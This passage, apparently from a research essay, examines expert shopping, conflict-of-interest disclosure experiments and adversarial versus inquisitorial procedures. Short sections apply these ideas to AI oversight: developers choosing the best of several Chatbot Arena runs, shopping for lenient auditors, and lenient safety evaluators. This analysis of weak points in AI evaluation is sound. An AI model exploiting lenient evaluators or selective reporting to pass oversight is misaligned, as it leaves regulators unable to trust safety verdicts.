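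Even a judge who knows how many experts were consulted can't correct accurately for the selection without knowing how widely experts in the field disagree. If the judge thinks the standard deviation is 5 when it is 10, the correction for the highest of ten estimates is only 7.7 points, half of what it should be. People may also reason badly about selected evidence. *Persuasion Bias in Science* tested a model like Di Tillio's in the laboratory. Participants playing a researcher selected their samples much as the theory predicted, but those playing the evaluator departed from it significantly. Participants in the researcher role always gained from being able to manipulate the sample.

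### Rules that keep consulted experts out of sight

US federal discovery rules protect lawyers who shop around for experts. Under *Rule 26. Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery*, a party may question any expert whose opinion the other side may present at trial. But it ordinarily may not find out what is known or thought by an expert whom the other side hired to prepare the case but does not plan to call as a witness. The main exception is for "exceptional circumstances", where the party has no practical way to get the same information elsewhere. A federal court in Louisiana held in 1990 that expert shopping was such a circumstance, but one in Alabama rejected that view in 2000. Gelbach notes that courts have also disagreed about whether the rule protects these experts' names.

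The secrecy is defensible because lawyers who had to give opponents every unfavorable expert opinion would have less reason to investigate the weaknesses in their own cases, which would hurt their clients.

English courts are less protective. In *Edwards-Tubb v JD Wetherspoon* (2011), a man claimed that a fall in a pub company's kitchen had left him with chronic pain. Before suing, he gave the company the names of three orthopaedic surgeons, as the procedure for injury claims required, but he later wanted to rely on a different expert. The Court of Appeal held that a party who wants to change medical experts should usually have to disclose the first expert's report, as Richard McKeown explains in Local Government Lawyer.

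The English rule has a gap at the start of a dispute, because someone who pays for private advice before that procedure begins can normally keep it secret, according to Litigation Letter's *Disclosure of expert's report*. A claimant with enough money can therefore shop for a favourable expert early. The rule also depends on the other side noticing a change of expert. According to the Law Gazette, the company would probably have suspected nothing if the claimant's lawyer had not used an expert missing from the original list.

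### Proposals to disclose the search

The American judge Richard Posner proposed that lawyers who call an expert should have to name every expert they had approached before that one. A jury that learned it was hearing a party's twentieth choice could reasonably infer that the party had a weak case. Gelbach agrees that disclosure would discourage lawyers from shopping for experts but shows that it would not always stop them.

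A plaintiff whose first expert finds no contamination could still gain by hiring a second, even if the jury hears about both. For example, a soil test might report contamination in clean soil 5 per cent of the time and miss real contamination 20 per cent of the time. The chance that the first expert finds nothing and the second finds contamination is then 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16 if the soil is contaminated and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 if it is clean. For a jury that started out thinking contamination as likely as not, the probability of contamination after hearing both results is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.0475), or about 77 per cent.

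Robertson doubts that this happens often. Few kinds of expert have known error rates of this sort, and a doctor judging whether a colleague was careless certainly doesn't. Jurors are also unlikely to do the calculation, and may treat one opinion on each side as a tie.

To end the practice altogether, Gelbach considers also excluding every expert after a party's first. If the party then called no expert, the court could infer that the first had given an unhelpful answer. But a party may have an innocent reason for replacing an expert, such as poor writing or an inability to explain things aloud, so judges would need discretion to allow it. Enforcement would also depend largely on lawyers' honesty, as much of American pre-trial disclosure already does. Gelbach leaves open whether exclusion would be worthwhile, since a second opinion is useful if the court also hears about the first.

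Disclosing what the other experts concluded seems better than disclosing only how many there were. In the example with ten experts on one side and two on the other, a judge who saw all twelve opinions could average them without knowing anything about bell curves. The average would be right in the long run and would typically miss by about 2.9 points. Gelbach discusses a version in which lawyers could use the reports of experts who did not testify to challenge the one who did. Sharing the reports would reveal far more of a lawyer's preparation than a count does, though courts could black out parts of them.

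### Experts with known leanings

Robertson's more serious objection to counting experts is that a competent lawyer often needs only one. Lawyers can use experts' track records, reputations and advertisements in lawyers' magazines to predict what they will say. It makes sense to do this before hiring, because each new expert charges a high hourly rate just to learn the facts. Robertson cites a study of doctors who often testified in lawsuits over brain injuries at birth, in which only 21 per cent divided their work about evenly between plaintiffs and defendants.

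Choosing an expert by past opinions can have as strong an effect as hiring many experts. A lawyer might rank a hundred experts by their past opinions and hire the one at the top. If past opinions predicted the new one perfectly, that expert would say about 75 in the example where the true value is 50. If the correlation were only 0.5, the expert would still say about 62.5 on average, slightly more than the highest of five experts chosen without knowing their past opinions. The lawyer could truthfully tell the court that no other expert had been consulted. Gelbach accepts that disclosure might work less well here, but notes that the other side can attack an expert who seems to have decided before seeing the case.

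Experts also sort themselves by deciding which side they will work for. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, analysed a postal survey of 206 American forensic psychologists who worked where the death penalty was legal. Their answers to 15 questions about capital punishment gave each of them a score from 1 (strong opposition) to 9 (strong support). They also said whether they had evaluated or would evaluate a defendant in a capital case for the prosecution, the defence or the court.

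| Would accept work from | Psychologists | Average support for the death penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the three | 140 | 3.33 |
| The defence only, or the defence and the court | 18 | 2.04 |
| The court only | 6 | 3.24 |
| None of them | 42 | 2.69 |
| The prosecution only, or the prosecution and the court | 0 | – |

Neal had expected strong supporters of the death penalty to prefer working for the prosecution, but nobody would work only for the prosecution. There were few strong supporters, as the average support score was only 3.08. Opponents did tend to prefer the defence, as Neal had predicted. Each extra point of support multiplied the odds of accepting work from anyone, rather than only from the defence, by about 3.5.

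These choices barely change the average expert available to each side. The 140 psychologists open to the prosecution averaged 3.33, and the 158 open to the defence averaged about 3.18, roughly an eighth of a standard deviation lower. But lawyers choose individual experts, and the defence can also hire 18 people, most of them firmly opposed to the death penalty, whom the prosecution can't. Those who refused all capital work also opposed the death penalty more than those who accepted some, so their absence affects even a court that picks its own expert.

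The survey shows that psychologists' attitudes and their willingness to take cases go together before any lawyer calls. It can't show whose cases these psychologists took, or whether their attitudes changed their conclusions about defendants. Neal did not ask whether they had ever turned down a case because of who was asking. The psychologists reported their attitudes and their willingness in the same set of questionnaires, so some may have given the answers they thought a fair-minded professional should give. The 140 who would work for anyone could still have leanings that lawyers know about.

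### Choosing which AI result to publish

An AI developer can choose a lenient evaluator, a favourable test or the best of several runs. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found developers choosing the best of several runs on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. Meta had privately tested 27 variants there before releasing Llama 4, and developers did not have to publish the scores of variants they dropped. The researchers, several of whom worked for Cohere, a rival developer, also entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069. Arena replied that the difference was just noise because the confidence intervals overlapped, but a developer that can publish the higher score benefits from that noise. Under the April 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, developers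 may still test several variants privately, but the score stays preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release, which should correct for a lucky first round. The evidence on the choice of tests is weaker. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared nine tests on which leading developers had published scores with ten on which they had not, and found no statistically significant sign of strategic reporting. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends standard terms of engagement to stop companies shopping for favourable auditors. Robertson's objection applies here too, because a company that already knows which auditor is lenient can hire that one first, on standard terms.

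## Does disclosing an interest let the decision-maker correct for it?

Disclosure is often the first response to a conflict of interest, and sometimes the only one. The expert keeps the fee and the client, and the decision-maker has to correct for any resulting bias, which requires knowing its direction and size. The direction is usually obvious from who is paying, but the size is much harder to judge.

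### The same report from two evaluators

Suppose a regulator thinks a new AI model is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and an outside evaluator then reports that it is safe. How much this should change the regulator's mind depends on how often the evaluator would have said so anyway. An independent evaluator might approve 90 per cent of safe models and 10 per cent of unsafe ones. A lenient evaluator, hoping for more work from the developer, might approve 98 per cent of safe models and 90 per cent of unsafe ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives

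odds of safety after approval = odds before × (share of safe models approved / share of unsafe models approved)

The odds of safety start at 1 to 1. Approval from the independent evaluator multiplies them by 9, raising the probability of safety to 90 per cent, while approval from the lenient one multiplies them by about 1.09, raising it to 52 per cent.

If the regulator learns only that the developer paid, it still doesn't know whether the evaluator is independent or lenient. If both seem equally likely, the probability of safety after approval is about 65 per cent, which is far too low for an independent evaluator and too high for a lenient one.

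Even a regulator who knew the exact approval rates could not recover the information the lenient evaluator left out. A regulator who trusted every verdict would judge 90 per cent of models correctly with the independent evaluator and 54 per cent with the lenient one, barely better than chance. The lenient evaluator gives most unsafe models the same verdict as safe ones, so nobody can tell them apart from the verdict alone. A constant overstatement, like that of the seller's surveyors, would do less harm, because anyone who knew its size could subtract it.

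Decision-makers must guess how large the bias is. Cain writes in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, a doctoral dissertation on disclosure, that a good guess would require knowing how much the adviser cares about professional standards, how tempting the payment is, and how such payments distort judgment. Most people think of conflicts of interest as a problem of deliberate corruption, so they correct too little for advisers who are biased without knowing it.

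Knowing the direction of a bias may not help much either. Cain and Don Moore asked 112 students questions on topics such as the population of the United States, with prizes for accuracy. Each student first saw a suggested answer that was 50 per cent too high or too low. Some read a warning that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high or too low. Others read that it was random, or saw only a vague warning. The suggestions strongly influenced the answers, and the type of warning made no significant difference.

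### Jars of coins

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reported the experiment that prompted much of the later research. The researchers divided 147 students into advisers and estimators and had them value six jars of coins, worth $18.16 on average. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators read an adviser's suggestion, then saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away.

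Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, while others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In one of the two groups with this conflict of interest, the conflict was disclosed in large type under the adviser's suggestion. Advisers also wrote down private estimates, with a bonus for accuracy, so the researchers could see how far each suggestion differed from what the adviser believed.

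| Average per jar | Adviser rewarded for accuracy | Adviser rewarded for high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser rewarded for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
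| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure roughly doubled the advisers' exaggeration. Advisers with an undisclosed conflict suggested values $3.32 above their private estimates, while those with a disclosed one went $7.10 above. Suggestions rose by $4 with disclosure, but the gap between them and the estimators' guesses grew by less than $2.50, a change that could be due to chance. Estimators' errors grew significantly. Their earnings fell by about a fifth, a drop that just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .052).

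Even an estimator who knew the average exaggeration could not have corrected for it reliably, because advisers in the disclosed group varied widely in how much they exaggerated (the standard deviation was $6.35). Subtracting the average of $7.10 from every suggestion would have been too much for the honest advisers and far too little for those who exaggerated most.

Nearly everyone undervalued the coin jars, so some inflated suggestions were closer to the truth than honest ones, and estimators who sensibly discounted the inflated suggestions could end up further away. When the interest was disclosed, guesses were almost exactly right on average, but individual guesses were further off than without disclosure.

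The researchers avoided this problem in a second experiment, later part of Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. In it, 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, each keeping the same adviser throughout. Advisers with an undisclosed conflict exaggerated by $31,351, while those who had to disclose their conflict in their own handwriting exaggerated by $51,562. Estimators discounted the disclosed advice significantly more, but not by enough, and they earned over a third less per house than those who received no warning.

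### Why a warning can make advice worse

Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why disclosure led advisers to exaggerate more. An adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice may exaggerate more to compensate, which they call strategic exaggeration. An adviser may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which they call moral licensing.

The evidence for moral licensing is stronger than the evidence for strategic exaggeration. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes follow-up experiments in which participants judged misleading advice less unethical when a disclosure came first. In the test of strategic exaggeration, many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased, but a smaller group toned it down because they feared listeners would ignore an obvious exaggeration.

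Ismayilov and Potters's *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* did not find these effects. Disclosure made no overall difference to how often advisers deceived or how much people trusted them. Advisers did not expect decision-makers to react much to disclosure, and did not find deception more acceptable after it.

Other researchers have found that disclosure makes advice less biased. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, discuss two such results, one from an experiment by Koch and Schmidt in which advisers could build a reputation and one from an experiment by Church and Kuang in which investors could punish bad advice. Cain and Banker object that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to detect. Koch and Schmidt gave advisers a narrow range that contained the true value, and feedback exposed those who named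 a figure outside it. Church and Kuang's advisers were certain to pay a penalty for bad advice if the investor asked for one.

Cain is defending earlier work here, but the objection applies well to expert witnesses. When a psychologist rounds up doubtful items on the PCL-R, no later event shows that the score was too high, so a reputation for slanting scores forms slowly.

The effect of disclosure may also depend on professional norms. Sah (2023), in *The paradox of disclosure*, reports experiments in which disclosure reminded advisers of their profession's standards. Disclosure improved their advice when those standards put the client first and made it worse when the standards favoured profit. Cain and Banker doubt that this extends to unintentional bias, because they think the better-controlled versions of these experiments showed only a reduction in deliberate lying.

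### How people respond to disclosures

Robertson (2010), in *Biased Advice*, repeated the coin-jar task online with simulated advisers who gave the average suggestions from the original experiment. He measured estimators' errors against unconflicted advisers' private estimates. The average error was $3.56 with an unconflicted adviser, $4.85 with an undisclosed conflict and $6.49 with a disclosed one. The last group also received more exaggerated advice, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the warning.

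Putting the warning before the advice reduced the error on the first jar by $1.06, perhaps because estimators had not yet fixed on the adviser's number. It had no clear benefit over all six jars. Even on the first jar, people who saw the warning first did no better than those who got less exaggerated advice and no warning.

Decision-makers trained in the subject do not necessarily correct better for a disclosed interest. Robertson cites an experiment in which physicians read summaries of research on a new drug, some of which disclosed a conflict of interest. The disclosures had no significant effect on how likely the physicians were to prescribe the drug.

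Disclosing an interest can make an adviser more persuasive. Sah and colleagues showed about 450 men a video of an actor playing a surgeon, who described surgery and radiation as treatments for prostate cancer. When the surgeon admitted a bias toward surgery, 74 per cent of the men chose surgery, compared with 65 per cent when he did not. The men seemed to take the admission as a sign of expertise. Taha and Petrocelli (2015), in *Disclosures About Disclosures*, suggest that people may also take disclosure as evidence of honesty.

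People may also follow advice they distrust because rejecting it feels rude. In another experiment, advisers gained if a partner chose the worse of two lotteries. Loewenstein and colleagues report that 52 per cent of partners followed the bad advice when the conflict was not disclosed, and 81 per cent when the adviser disclosed it. Partners who were told of the conflict trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to take it. Sah reports that in a later version, 84 per cent followed the advice when the adviser disclosed the conflict, and 52 per cent when a third party did. A juror who will never meet the expert probably feels little of this pressure, but panel members who must keep working together could feel a lot of it.

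*Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest* (Rose, Sah and colleagues, 2021) reports a field experiment at the Cleveland Clinic that was designed to avoid that pressure. It tested letters that told patients about their physician's financial ties to industry. According to Sah, the study had just over 1,900 patients, and the hospital sent the letters before their appointments. Afterwards, 57 per cent of patients were aware of the conflict, but the letters made no significant difference to their trust in the physician or to missed appointments. Patients had understood the information but found no use for it, and looking for another doctor would have been difficult.

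### Jurors and hired guns

Jurors react to signs that an expert testifies for a living. In three experiments, Cooper and Neuhaus (2000, *Hired Gun Effect*) varied features such as an expert's pay, credentials and frequency of testifying. Participants neither liked nor believed experts who earned a lot and testified often. Cooper and Neuhaus expected jurors to rely on these cues mainly when they could not follow the testimony, and they found the effect again when the testimony was complex.

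High pay and frequent work are poor measures of an expert's bias. An expert may be in demand because lawyers know what answer they will get, or because the expert is unusually good. If both sides hire highly paid experts who testify often, the jury may distrust both and still not know who is right.

Distrust helps only if jurors distrust slanted opinions more than sound ones. Suppose they hear 50 sound opinions and 50 slanted ones and believe 80 per cent of each kind. If a warning lowers that to 40 per cent of each, half of the opinions they believe are still slanted, and they reject 20 more sound ones. Jurors who could tell good evidence from bad might believe 80 per cent of the sound opinions and only 20 per cent of the slanted ones. Studies that measure only how much people trust an expert can't distinguish these outcomes.

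Real jurors describe a more careful process than the hired-gun experiments might suggest. *Jurors' Evaluations of Expert Testimony* (Ivkovic and Hans, 2003) analysed interviews with 55 jurors from seven civil trials and concluded that they considered both the expert and the content of the testimony, which counts against the common complaint that jurors judge experts mainly on personal impressions. But *Empirical Analysis of Juries in Tort Cases* warns that jurors' accounts after a trial are imperfect reconstructions. Jurors can also sincerely try to weigh technical evidence without being able to.

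Unlike interviews, experiments can hold the evidence constant. Koehler and colleagues (2016), in *Science, Technology, or the Expert Witness*, used an online experiment and a realistic jury simulation to study how people weigh forensic evidence. People judged identical evidence to be stronger when the examiner had more experience and a more impressive background, according to Palo Alto University's *Experience Trumps Science in Influencing Jurors*. Experience is a reasonable cue, but a party with money can hire experienced experts, and an impressive expert can be as biased as any other.

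Disclosing an expert's pay also leaves out other influences. Curley, Munro and Dror (2022), in *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making*, describe forensic scientists who already know that a suspect has confessed when they interpret the physical evidence. If the confession influences their interpretation, jurors who treat the confession and the forensic findings as separate evidence will in effect count the confession twice.

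### Uses that don't depend on discounting

Disclosure may do more good by changing what experts do before they give advice than by helping decision-makers correct for an interest. Sah reports that advisers who know they must disclose conflicts of interest tend to avoid them so that they can declare none. Loewenstein and colleagues cite similar findings on public safety information, where the benefits came more often from disclosers changing their behavior than from the public making better choices.

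Outsiders can use disclosures in ways that a decision-maker in the middle of a case can't. Court records showed who usually hired each doctor who read coal miners' X-rays, and without those records researchers couldn't have compared the doctors. Robertson suggests that regulators could go further and publish how advisers with conflicts behave. A judge who learns that a doctor has found no disease in 99 per cent of readings knows far more than one who learns only that an employer paid for the latest reading. Still, that record mostly shows that the doctor's next negative reading will be nearly worthless, so the judge needs another reader to find out whether the miner is ill.

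Disclosure also supports recusal, where someone with an interest steps aside from a decision. A panel can exclude a member over a declared interest without estimating how biased that member is. But it may lose knowledge it can't replace. In Robertson's experiment, people with no adviser were off by $9.76 on average, about 1.5 times the error of those with a biased adviser and a disclosure.

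## When do two opposed experts bring out the truth?

A decision-maker who can't tell how biased one expert is can also hear from an expert biased the other way. Common-law courts rely on this, and economists have worked out when it should succeed. Many of their models assume that a party can hide evidence but not fake it, so they give more reason for optimism about documents than about expert opinions.

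### Evidence that parties can hide but not forge

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. In their model, where parties can withhold evidence but cannot lie, a sophisticated and well-informed decision-maker may not need that competition.

Suppose a company has a certificate that rates its machine's safety from 1 to 5, with each score equally likely. The company wants a regulator to think the machine is safe, and it can show the certificate or withhold it. If the regulator took silence to mean an average score of 3, companies with a 4 or 5 would show their certificates. The silent companies would then be those with a 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so a company with a 3 would do better to show its certificate too. That leaves the 1s and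 2s, which average 1.5, so a company with a 2 would also show its certificate. Only companies with a 1 would stay silent, so a regulator who assumes the worst of silence learns every score from the company alone.

A naive regulator who treats silence as a 3 will overrate every machine that scored 1 or 2. Competition can correct this. Suppose a rival has the same certificate and wants the regulator to think the machine is dangerous. The company will show a 4 or 5, and the rival will show a 1 or 2. If neither shows the score because it is a 3, the regulator's guess of 3 is correct. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition can replace sophistication like this when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

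The second party's interests must oppose the company's. If that party is a testing firm that hopes for the company's next contract, both will hide the 1s and 2s, and the naive regulator will be no better off than with the company alone.

The regulator must also know that the company has a certificate. If half of all machines were never tested and the regulator can't tell which, companies with a 1 or 2 can hide among the untested ones. A regulator who understands this will value a silent company's machine at about 2.6, which is too high for machines with hidden scores and too low for untested machines, which average 3. A rival could expose the companies that hide low scores, but only with a copy of the certificate.

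Finally, the certificates must be hard to forge. If forgery were free and undetectable, every company would show a 5 and every rival a 1, and the regulator would hear the same two claims whatever the truth. Emons and Fluet studied the intermediate case, in which parties can distort evidence at a cost, in *Accuracy versus Falsification Costs*. In their model, each party distorts less when both testify than when it testifies alone.

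Expert opinions are often closer to claims that can be faked than to evidence that can be verified. If a psychologist chooses the higher score for doubtful items on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), an opposing expert can disagree with each rating but can't prove any of them false.

### Why two advocates may search harder than one investigator

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argue in *Advocates* that two people who each look for evidence for one side can be cheaper to motivate than one neutral investigator who looks for both, if the employer can pay them only according to the decision that results.

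A regulator may loosen the rules on a chemical, tighten them or leave them alone. There may be evidence for loosening, evidence for tightening, or both. If there is both, the evidence cancels out and the rules should stay as they are. Looking for either kind of evidence costs $1,000 and succeeds 30 per cent of the time. The regulator can't see how hard anyone has looked, and a bonus for leaving the rules alone would reward people for doing nothing, so the regulator pays a bonus only when the rules change.

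A single investigator who makes one search has a 30 per cent chance of earning the bonus. Making both searches raises this only to 42 per cent, the chance that exactly one succeeds, because the second search sometimes cancels what the first one found. The second search costs $1,000, so the bonus must be at least $1,000 / 0.12, or about $8,333, to make it worthwhile. At that bonus, the regulator pays an average of $3,500 for $2,000 worth of searching.

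Two advocates, each paid only if the rules move in their own direction, do the same work for less than a single investigator. Each has a 0.3 × 0.7 = 21 per cent chance of finding evidence that the other side doesn't cancel. A bonus of about $4,762 is enough to make each of them search, and the regulator pays the two a total of $2,000 on average. If each search succeeded half the time or more, no bonus tied to a change in the rules would persuade a single investigator to make both searches, because the second wouldn't raise the chance of being paid.

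The advantage depends on how the regulator can pay. If the regulator paid a bonus of $3,333 for each piece of evidence, as software companies pay bounties for bugs, one investigator would do both searches for $2,000 on average. *Partisan Advocates* extends the theory to contracts that reward information as well as decisions, and still finds partisans cheaper to hire than impartial agents. In the economist Robert Dur's model of political advisers, however, competition made advisers less willing to produce information.

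### Juries that take evidence at face value

Lawyers show juries selected evidence, and jurors may not account for the selection. Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, modelled a jury that starts out prejudiced and treats such evidence as a random sample. The jury still reaches the decision it would make with full information, as long as both sides choose to produce evidence.

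A simplified version shows how this can happen. A drug helps 60 per cent of patients, and its maker and an opponent are in court over how well it works. Each side pays $100 per patient to investigate cases and shows the jury only those that help its argument. The jury takes the share of successes it sees as the drug's success rate. Since six patients in ten improve, the maker spends about $167 on average to find a success, while the opponent spends $250 to find a failure. Each side stops when one more case would cost more than it is likely to gain. If both have the same amount at stake, this happens when

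successes shown / failures shown = cost of finding a failure / cost of finding a success = 250 / 167 = 1.5

The jury therefore sees 60 per cent successes, which is correct. Each side has hidden everything that doesn't help its case, but the facts make successes easier to find than failures. Prejudice is offset in a similar way. If the jury starts as though it had already seen ten extra successes, the maker has less reason to look for more and stops ten successes sooner.

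The result depends on both sides having similar costs and stakes. If the maker can investigate patients for $50 each because it already has their records, the jury will see three successes for every failure and think the drug helps 75 per cent of patients. The same happens if the maker has twice as much at stake. In Demougin and Deffains's model, from *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, a given level of justice costs society less when the parties investigate, but each party's wealth limits its investigation. An inquisitorial court can be better because the state controls all the spending.

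Froeb and Kobayashi later took a more cautious view. In *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000), a court either compares the most favourable evidence from each side or has a neutral investigator average a sample. The parties have better information but the investigator is neutral, so neither system is always better. The earlier example of experts valuing something worth 50 illustrates how selection reduces accuracy. When each side shows the most helpful of five opinions, the midpoint is right on average but typically misses by 4.7 points, while the average of all ten opinions would typically miss by 3.2.

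*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) is more favourable to the adversarial system. Shin compares an arbitrator who investigates alone with one who hears two opposing parties, and assumes the first arbitrator knows as much on average as the parties do. Hearing the parties is still better, because the arbitrator can place the burden of proof on one of them.

Suppose an employer and an injured worker disagree over who caused an accident, and each is equally likely to be right. The employer has a 90 per cent chance of holding conclusive evidence and the worker has a 10 per cent chance. Each shows the evidence only if it helps their own case. If neither shows any, the arbitrator should rule for the worker, because an employer in the right would probably have had proof. This rule gives the wrong answer in only 5 per cent of cases. An arbitrator who investigates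 alone and finds the cause half the time must guess in the other half, and gets 25 per cent of cases wrong. The rule does better here because the parties' information is unequal. If each had a 50 per cent chance of holding the evidence, both procedures would get 25 per cent wrong. The arbitrator must also know which party is likely to be better informed.

### Contests in the laboratory

*Deterrence, settlement, and litigation under adversarial versus inquisitorial systems* (Guerra, Maraki and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments that have produced mixed results. In 1972, Thibaut and colleagues had either one or two people present the facts of a case. The decision-makers' initial bias had less influence on their final decisions when there were two presenters.

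In 2000 Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek tested whether an adversarial or an inquisitorial procedure was better at uncovering a hidden fact. Their participants argued a dispute in which one party, "Mr. Right", should win and the other, "Mr. Wrong", should lose. In the adversarial version, the parties controlled the investigation and a referee stayed passive until the decision. In the inquisitorial version, the referee ran the investigation.

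When only Mr. Wrong knew the discrediting fact, the inquisitorial procedure revealed more and led to more accurate decisions. When Mr. Right had a clue about it, the adversarial procedure did better on both. This is probably because an opponent has a strong motive to press a weak point but must first suspect where it is.

Shin predicted that when the decisive fact never came out, adversarial referees would decide more accurately than inquisitorial ones. Block and Parker (2000) examined such cases in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, and according to Guerra and colleagues, the inquisitorial referees were more accurate. Adversarial referees were also more inclined to divide the stake equally, which was always partly wrong because one side deserved to win outright.

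In *Nothing But the Truth*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) tested opposed experts by having 324 students answer maths problems with two possible answers. Students earned 50 cents for each right answer and lost 50 cents for each wrong one. For every problem, two participants saw the correct answer and each recommended an answer to the rest. One of these experts earned money when the solvers got the problem right, and the other earned money when they got it wrong. Everyone knew this, but the solvers didn't know which expert was which.

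The experimenters then varied the rules. In some versions, an expert who lied paid a penalty. In others, the two experts exchanged reasons for up to three rounds, and the solvers read a transcript. *Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009) used the same experiments to compare solvers with high and low scores on a standard maths test, and to compare hard problems with easy ones.

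| Condition | Rise in chance of a correct answer | Average earnings, low scorers | Average earnings, high scorers | Average earnings on hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No experts | – | $0.09 | $0.16 | $0.02 |
| Two opposed experts | 14 points | $0.07 | $0.19 | $0.13 |
| Opposed experts who exchange reasons at no cost | 44 points | $0.27 | $0.34 | $0.12 |
| Opposed experts, $1 penalty for lying | 51 points | $0.28 | $0.32 | $0.36 |
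| Opposed experts, $15 penalty for lying | 56 points | $0.35 | $0.36 | $0.40 |

Boudreau and McCubbins conclude that competition alone improves decisions, but their figures support this only weakly. The confidence interval for the 14-point rise just includes zero, and solvers with competing experts did not earn significantly more than solvers without experts. The benefit came from problems where both experts told the truth. Solvers seem to have assumed that two experts who agreed must be right, which worked well because both experts lied about the same problem only twice.

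Exchanging reasons did not make the experts more honest. The expert who gained from right answers always told the truth and the other always lied, but the exchange often let solvers see whose reasoning was sound. It helped much less on hard problems, where solvers who read it earned no more than those who saw only the two recommendations. An argument between experts helps people who can follow it, and many solvers probably could not follow the arguments on hard problems.

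Penalties helped even on hard problems, and a $1 penalty worked nearly as well as a $15 one, although a successful liar could earn as much as $5.50. But the experimenters knew the right answers and caught every lie in these tests. In other tests, they checked the experts' answers only half the time and corrected any lies they found. This raised the chance of a correct answer by 23 percentage points on its own, and by 46 when experts caught lying also lost $1. No one could check the two valuations of Dell this way, because no one knew the right answer.

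### Discerning jurors or only sceptical ones

American courts count on opposing experts to expose bad science. Levett notes in *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science* that the US Supreme Court described them as an effective safeguard in *Daubert*, its 1993 decision on when judges should admit scientific evidence. The safeguard works only if it leads jurors to trust weak research less than strong research.

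In 2008, Levett and Kovera tested whether an opposing expert helps jurors recognise flawed research. Mock jurors read a trial transcript in which the defence expert's research was either sound or flawed. The prosecution had no expert, an expert who gave standard testimony, or one who addressed the methods behind the defence expert's research. An opposing expert made jurors more sceptical of all the expert testimony and more likely to convict, whether the defence expert's research was sound or flawed. Explaining the flaws did not help jurors tell the difference. Kovera's research summary, *Expert Evidence*, notes that opposing experts do identify flaws when asked to testify against weak research, so the problem seems to be how jurors use the criticism.

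Much the same happens when experts testify about the reliability of eyewitnesses. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* describes a summary of 12 studies from before 1995. In 10 of them, the expert made jurors more sceptical of eyewitnesses. Eight of the studies could also show whether jurors had become better at telling good eyewitness conditions from bad ones, and only two found that they had.

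A later experiment, reported in *Individual versus group decision making*, had a better result when mock jurors could talk to each other. Cross-examination that exposed the flaws in a weak expert's evidence made them more sensitive to the difference in quality between two experts, partly by making their deliberations more productive. This may explain why cross-examination failed in earlier studies without deliberation. A juror who understands the criticism can explain it to the others, so a panel that votes as soon as the experts finish loses this benefit.

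Cross-examination in real trials is less dependable. Chin and colleagues cite reviews of trial transcripts in which it did not always expose the uncertainties in expert evidence and sometimes gave prosecution witnesses a chance to repair weaknesses in their testimony.

### Experts who testify together

Australian courts developed another way to hear opposed experts, called concurrent evidence or, informally, the hot tub. The experts usually meet before the hearing and write down where they agree and disagree. They then give evidence side by side, and the judge takes them through the disputed points. Each expert can respond to the other and question them directly, and the lawyers can question both. Ordinary cross-examination leaves the questioning to lawyers, who may not understand the subject well enough to follow up an evasive answer.

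Supporters expect experts to moderate their views and drop weak claims when someone from their own field is listening. Critics reply that each expert still feels pressure from the party that called them. Chin and colleagues point out that two experts can agree and both be wrong. In the maths experiment, agreement was a good sign because one of the experts gained by telling the truth, but agreement between two experts who share their field's blind spot gives no such assurance.

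Evaluations in Australia and England have relied mostly on the opinions of judges, lawyers and experts who took part, which have tended to be favourable. Participants can judge whether the procedure saved time or made a dispute easier to follow, but they can't easily tell whether it led to the right decision, because a judge whose experts agreed on a mistake would probably also have found the discussion helpful. Chin and colleagues found limited evidence that procedures involving several experts work as intended, and especially that they are more efficient overall.

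### What a useful contest needs

Two opposed experts can bring out the truth only if someone who understands the subject can check their claims. When an evaluator reports that an AI model failed a dangerous task in 95 of 100 attempts, an opposing expert can read the transcripts and repeat the test. If the evaluator reports only that the risk is acceptable, the panel will hear one expert's judgment against another's.

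An opponent also needs access to the same evidence. In Block's experiment, giving the opponent even a clue changed which procedure worked better. An AI developer's opponent often starts without one, because the developer runs the internal tests and decides who sees the results. A panel could give the opposing evaluator the same model access and test records as the developer's own evaluator. If that isn't possible, the panel may do better to investigate for itself.

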